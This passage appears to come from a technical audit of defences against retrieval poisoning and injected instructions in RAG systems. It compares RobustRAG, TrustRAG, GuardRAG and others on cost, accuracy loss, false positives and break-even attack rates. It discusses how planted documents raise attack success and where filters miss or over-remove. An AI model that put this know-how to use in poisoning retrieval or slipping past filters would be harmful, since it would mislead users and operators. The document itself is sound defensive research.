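| TrustRAG, first stage | 1 | 1.3–1.4 | – | 125 ms |
| Perplexity filter | 1 | – | – | 503 ms |
| GuardRAG | 1 | – | 7.7 s | – |
| InstructRAG | 1 | 1.4–3.4 | 1.6 s | – |
| AstuteRAG | 3 | 1.7–2.0 | – | – |
| TrustRAG, complete | 3 | 2.1–2.3 | – | – |
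| RAGuard, leave-one-out filter | 6 with five documents | – | – | – |
| RobustRAG | 11 with ten documents | 11.2–12.1 | 12.0 s | – |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11 with ten documents | – | 11.3 s | 7,258 ms for contradiction checks |

RobustRAG makes one model call per document and one for the final answer. Zhou and colleagues report that it makes 11 calls and takes about 12 times as long as plain RAG. These figures are probably for ten documents, because the five they normally retrieve would take only six calls. The per-document calls don't depend on one another, so an operator with enough hardware can run them at the same time.

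More calls don't necessarily cost more, because many services charge by the token. In the tests by Jiao and colleagues, RobustRAG used 1,476 tokens per question across multiple calls, and InstructRAG used 1,466 in a single call. RobustRAG splits the documents among its calls, so the generator processes each document only once.

The leave-one-out filter is much worse in this respect. Each of the k documents appears in k of its k + 1 calls, so the generator reads k² documents in total, which is 25 instead of five, or 100 instead of ten. If the filter removes one document, the final answer needs no extra call, because the filter has already generated the answer without that document. Kumar and colleagues can run the calls as a batch on a local model in about the time of two ordinary generations, but a service that charges by the token would still charge for every call. They also suggest testing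 only a random half of the documents. With five documents and one planted text, the filter would then test three and have a 40% chance of not testing the planted one. They haven't measured how much protection this loses. Their untested version for several planted texts would need up to ten calls to remove two of five documents.

GuardRAG made no extra calls and used 408 tokens per question, yet it took almost five times as long as InstructRAG. Jiao and colleagues don't explain why. Clustering ten documents should take very little time, judging by RAGDefender's 19 milliseconds, so computing the embeddings or the rest of their set-up may account for most of GuardRAG's running time. They give no time for plain RAG, so we don't know how much delay GuardRAG adds.

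Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender runs 12.36 times as fast as RobustRAG and 1.53 times as fast as Discern-and-Answer. The 19-millisecond time in the table was probably measured with a smaller encoder than the one in their paper, which has 1.5 billion parameters and would be slower on an ordinary processor.

Contradiction checking is slow because it compares every pair of documents. Ten documents form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples the work. The original ReliabilityRAG compares short answers, which should be faster than the audit's version, but it needs extra generator calls.

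### Correct answers lost when nobody attacks

Zhou and colleagues also ran the defences on clean documents. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Generator | Dataset | No documents | Plain RAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, first stage | TrustRAG, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 64% | 82% | 54% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | NQ | 76% | 76% | 45% | 76% | 84% |
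| GPT-4o | MS MARCO | 80% | 81% | 56% | 77% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo | HotpotQA | 57% | 78% | 54% | 74% | 78% |
| Mistral Nemo | NQ | 70% | 69% | 57% | 66% | 69% |
| Mistral Nemo | MS MARCO | 70% | 82% | 72% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38% | 71% | 54% | 70% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ | 70% | 71% | 61% | 65% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MS MARCO | 75% | 79% | 72% | 81% | 85% |

The keyword version of RobustRAG reduced the number of correct answers in all nine cases. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by 28 points for GPT-4o, 24 for Mistral and 17 for Llama, leaving all three at 54%. RobustRAG's difficulty with questions that need two documents may explain these losses, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o lost 31 points on NQ, where Mistral lost 12 and Llama lost 10. The keyword step seems to work poorly with GPT-4o, perhaps because of how GPT-4o words its answers.

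In seven of the nine cases, RobustRAG scored lower than the same model with no documents at all. An operator who ran GPT-4o this way would get more correct answers, and complete protection from planted documents, by switching retrieval off. (That wouldn't work for questions about recent events or private files.)

TrustRAG's first stage lost about three points on average. The complete system gained about four, because its second stage adds the generator's own knowledge. Only GPT-4o and Llama gained, while Mistral scored the same as with plain RAG. Each score is based on 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. RobustRAG's losses with GPT-4o are far too large to be explained that way.

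### Harmless documents removed

Kumar and Sahaym measured false-positive rates on general, medical, financial and legal documents, with each filter at the threshold it would actually use.

| Filter | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| RAGDefender | 5.7% | 2.5% (general) | 11.9% (financial) |
| Filter of Cheng and colleagues | 9.8% | 6.5% (general) | 11.5% (medical) |
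| DRS | 10.3% | 3.5% (medical) | 15.4% (general) |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4% | 1.4% (medical) | 66.5% (financial) |
| Contradiction check | 42.0% | 18.5% (medical) | 53.2% (financial) |

Results differ widely between corpora, which the averages don't show. TrustRAG's first stage removed almost no harmless medical documents but two thirds of the harmless financial ones, possibly because financial reports repeat so much standard wording that ordinary documents exceed its fixed similarity thresholds. The same stage caught 99% of the planted texts in the financial corpus, but Kumar and Sahaym argue that a filter that blocks over half of the harmless documents does not count as a detector.

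Setting the threshold on clean data doesn't guarantee the intended false-positive rate either. DRS was set to remove 1% of harmless documents but removed ten times as many. Its threshold was based on the documents retrieved for only 20 questions.

These rates come from attacked questions, and a filter may behave differently when no passages are planted. On single-passage questions, RAGDefender removes at least one of the five passages even if all are genuine, a false-positive rate of 20% or more. It can remove four if the clustering separates one passage from the others and three of the five contain most of the top keywords, because the formula then gives 5 − 1 = 4 planted passages. On an attacked question, most of the removed passages are planted, so the audit's 5.7% probably understates the loss on ordinary questions.

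The audit's run of the released code is consistent with this. RAGDefender removed 5% of the clean passages when it received five planted and five clean NQ passages. It removed 25% of the clean passages when it received only the five passages closest to the question and the planted texts didn't contain a copy of the question. In that case, about half of the five passages were planted.

The leave-one-out filter can also discard the passage with the answer. With the fine-tuned retriever and 30% of the passages poisoned, Kumar and colleagues found that the genuine passage was among the retrieved documents for 31.8% of questions before filtering and 27.4% after. The filter therefore removed about one in seven of the genuine passages that the retriever had found. With 10% poisoned, the loss was half a percentage point or less. Kumar and colleagues didn't run the filter on a clean corpus.

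### Why harmless paraphrases look like an attack

GuardRAG's accuracy on clean documents fell from 90% to 72% when Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of the correct passages. The average clustering threshold barely changed (0.675 without paraphrases, 0.678 with them), but more documents lay within it. Without the paraphrases, clustering removed an average of only 0.8 of the ten documents.

The suspicion score makes this worse. Without an attack, several paraphrases of the correct passage are likely to score highest as a group, so GuardRAG removes the documents most likely to contain the answer.

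GuardRAG had a higher false-positive rate when documents had near-identical copies, but it lost no correct answers because most of the documents it removed were duplicates and it kept one copy of each.

The loss of accuracy from paraphrases could be larger on private documents. In the Macungie example, GuardRAG left only an advertisement for apartments, but the generator still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory, which it couldn't do for a company's notice policy. Jiao and colleagues also don't report accuracy on these clean sets without GuardRAG, so even the 90% may include some loss.

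### Ten attacks in 10,000 questions

Suppose an operator runs Llama 3.1 8B with RobustRAG on 10,000 questions like HotpotQA's, and ten of them are attacked, each with one planted document containing an injected instruction. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, RobustRAG raised Llama's accuracy under this attack from 3% to 55%, but lowered its accuracy on clean documents from 71% to 54%.

| | Questions | Correct, plain RAG | Correct, RobustRAG | Change |
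|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 10 | 0.3 | 5.5 | +5 |
| Not attacked | 9,990 | 7,093 | 5,395 | −1,698 |

RobustRAG saves about five correct answers and loses about 1,700. With ten documents per question, it also makes 100,000 extra calls, or 10,000 for each attacked question. With GPT-4o, it would lose about 2,800 correct answers and save none, because GPT-4o's accuracy under the same attack was 60% with or without the defence.

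In general, let a be the share of questions attacked, g the gain in accuracy on those questions, and l the loss on the rest. A defence removes more correct answers than it saves when

(1 − a) · l > a · g, or equivalently a < l / (l + g).

For RobustRAG with Llama, l is 0.17 and g is 0.52, so the defence produces more correct answers than plain RAG only if more than about 25% of all questions are attacked.

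If only ten questions in 10,000 are attacked, a defence can save at most ten correct answers. Losing just over 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the other questions would cancel the benefit of even a perfect defence, and a test with 100 questions can't detect a loss that small. TrustRAG left Mistral's accuracy on clean HotpotQA documents unchanged at 78%, but the true effect could easily be a loss or a gain of several points.

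With GPT-4o, TrustRAG raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 82% to 84% on clean data and from 52% to 84% under a single-text PoisonedRAG attack. If both figures held exactly for a system that received 10,000 ordinary questions and 10 attacked ones, TrustRAG would add about 200 correct answers on the ordinary questions and three on the attacked ones, so nearly all of the benefit would be unrelated to security.

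A false answer chosen by an attacker may do much more harm than a missing one. RobustRAG lowered the attack success rate with Llama from 95% to 4%, so it would prevent about nine successful attacks in this example. To justify using it, the operator would have to consider each attack at least as bad as losing about 186 correct answers. That could be reasonable for a system that advises on drug doses, but probably not for one that answers trivia questions.

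The same weighing applies to single documents. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule from decision theory, under which a filter should remove a document if its probability of being poisoned is at least

1 / (1 + ρ),

where ρ is the cost of letting a poisoned document through divided by the cost of removing a harmless one. If ρ is 20, the highest of their illustrative values, the filter should act at a probability of about 5%.

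In the example, suppose GuardRAG retrieves ten documents per question and five are planted for each attacked question. Even if it removes all 50 planted documents, its clustering will also remove about 8,000 harmless ones at the rate measured on clean data. Fewer than 1% of the removed documents are then poisoned, so the operator can't treat each removal as a sign of an attack. On average, the removals are justified only if ρ is at least 160.

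Using a defence selectively can reduce the losses. Kumar and colleagues suggest running the leave-one-out filter only on high-stakes questions or those where the generator has low confidence. RobustRAG with Llama would break even only if a selection of about 40 questions included all ten attacked ones. Low confidence may be a poor way to find the attacked questions, since Ren and colleagues found that Llama gave its tokens higher probabilities when it answered from poisoned documents.
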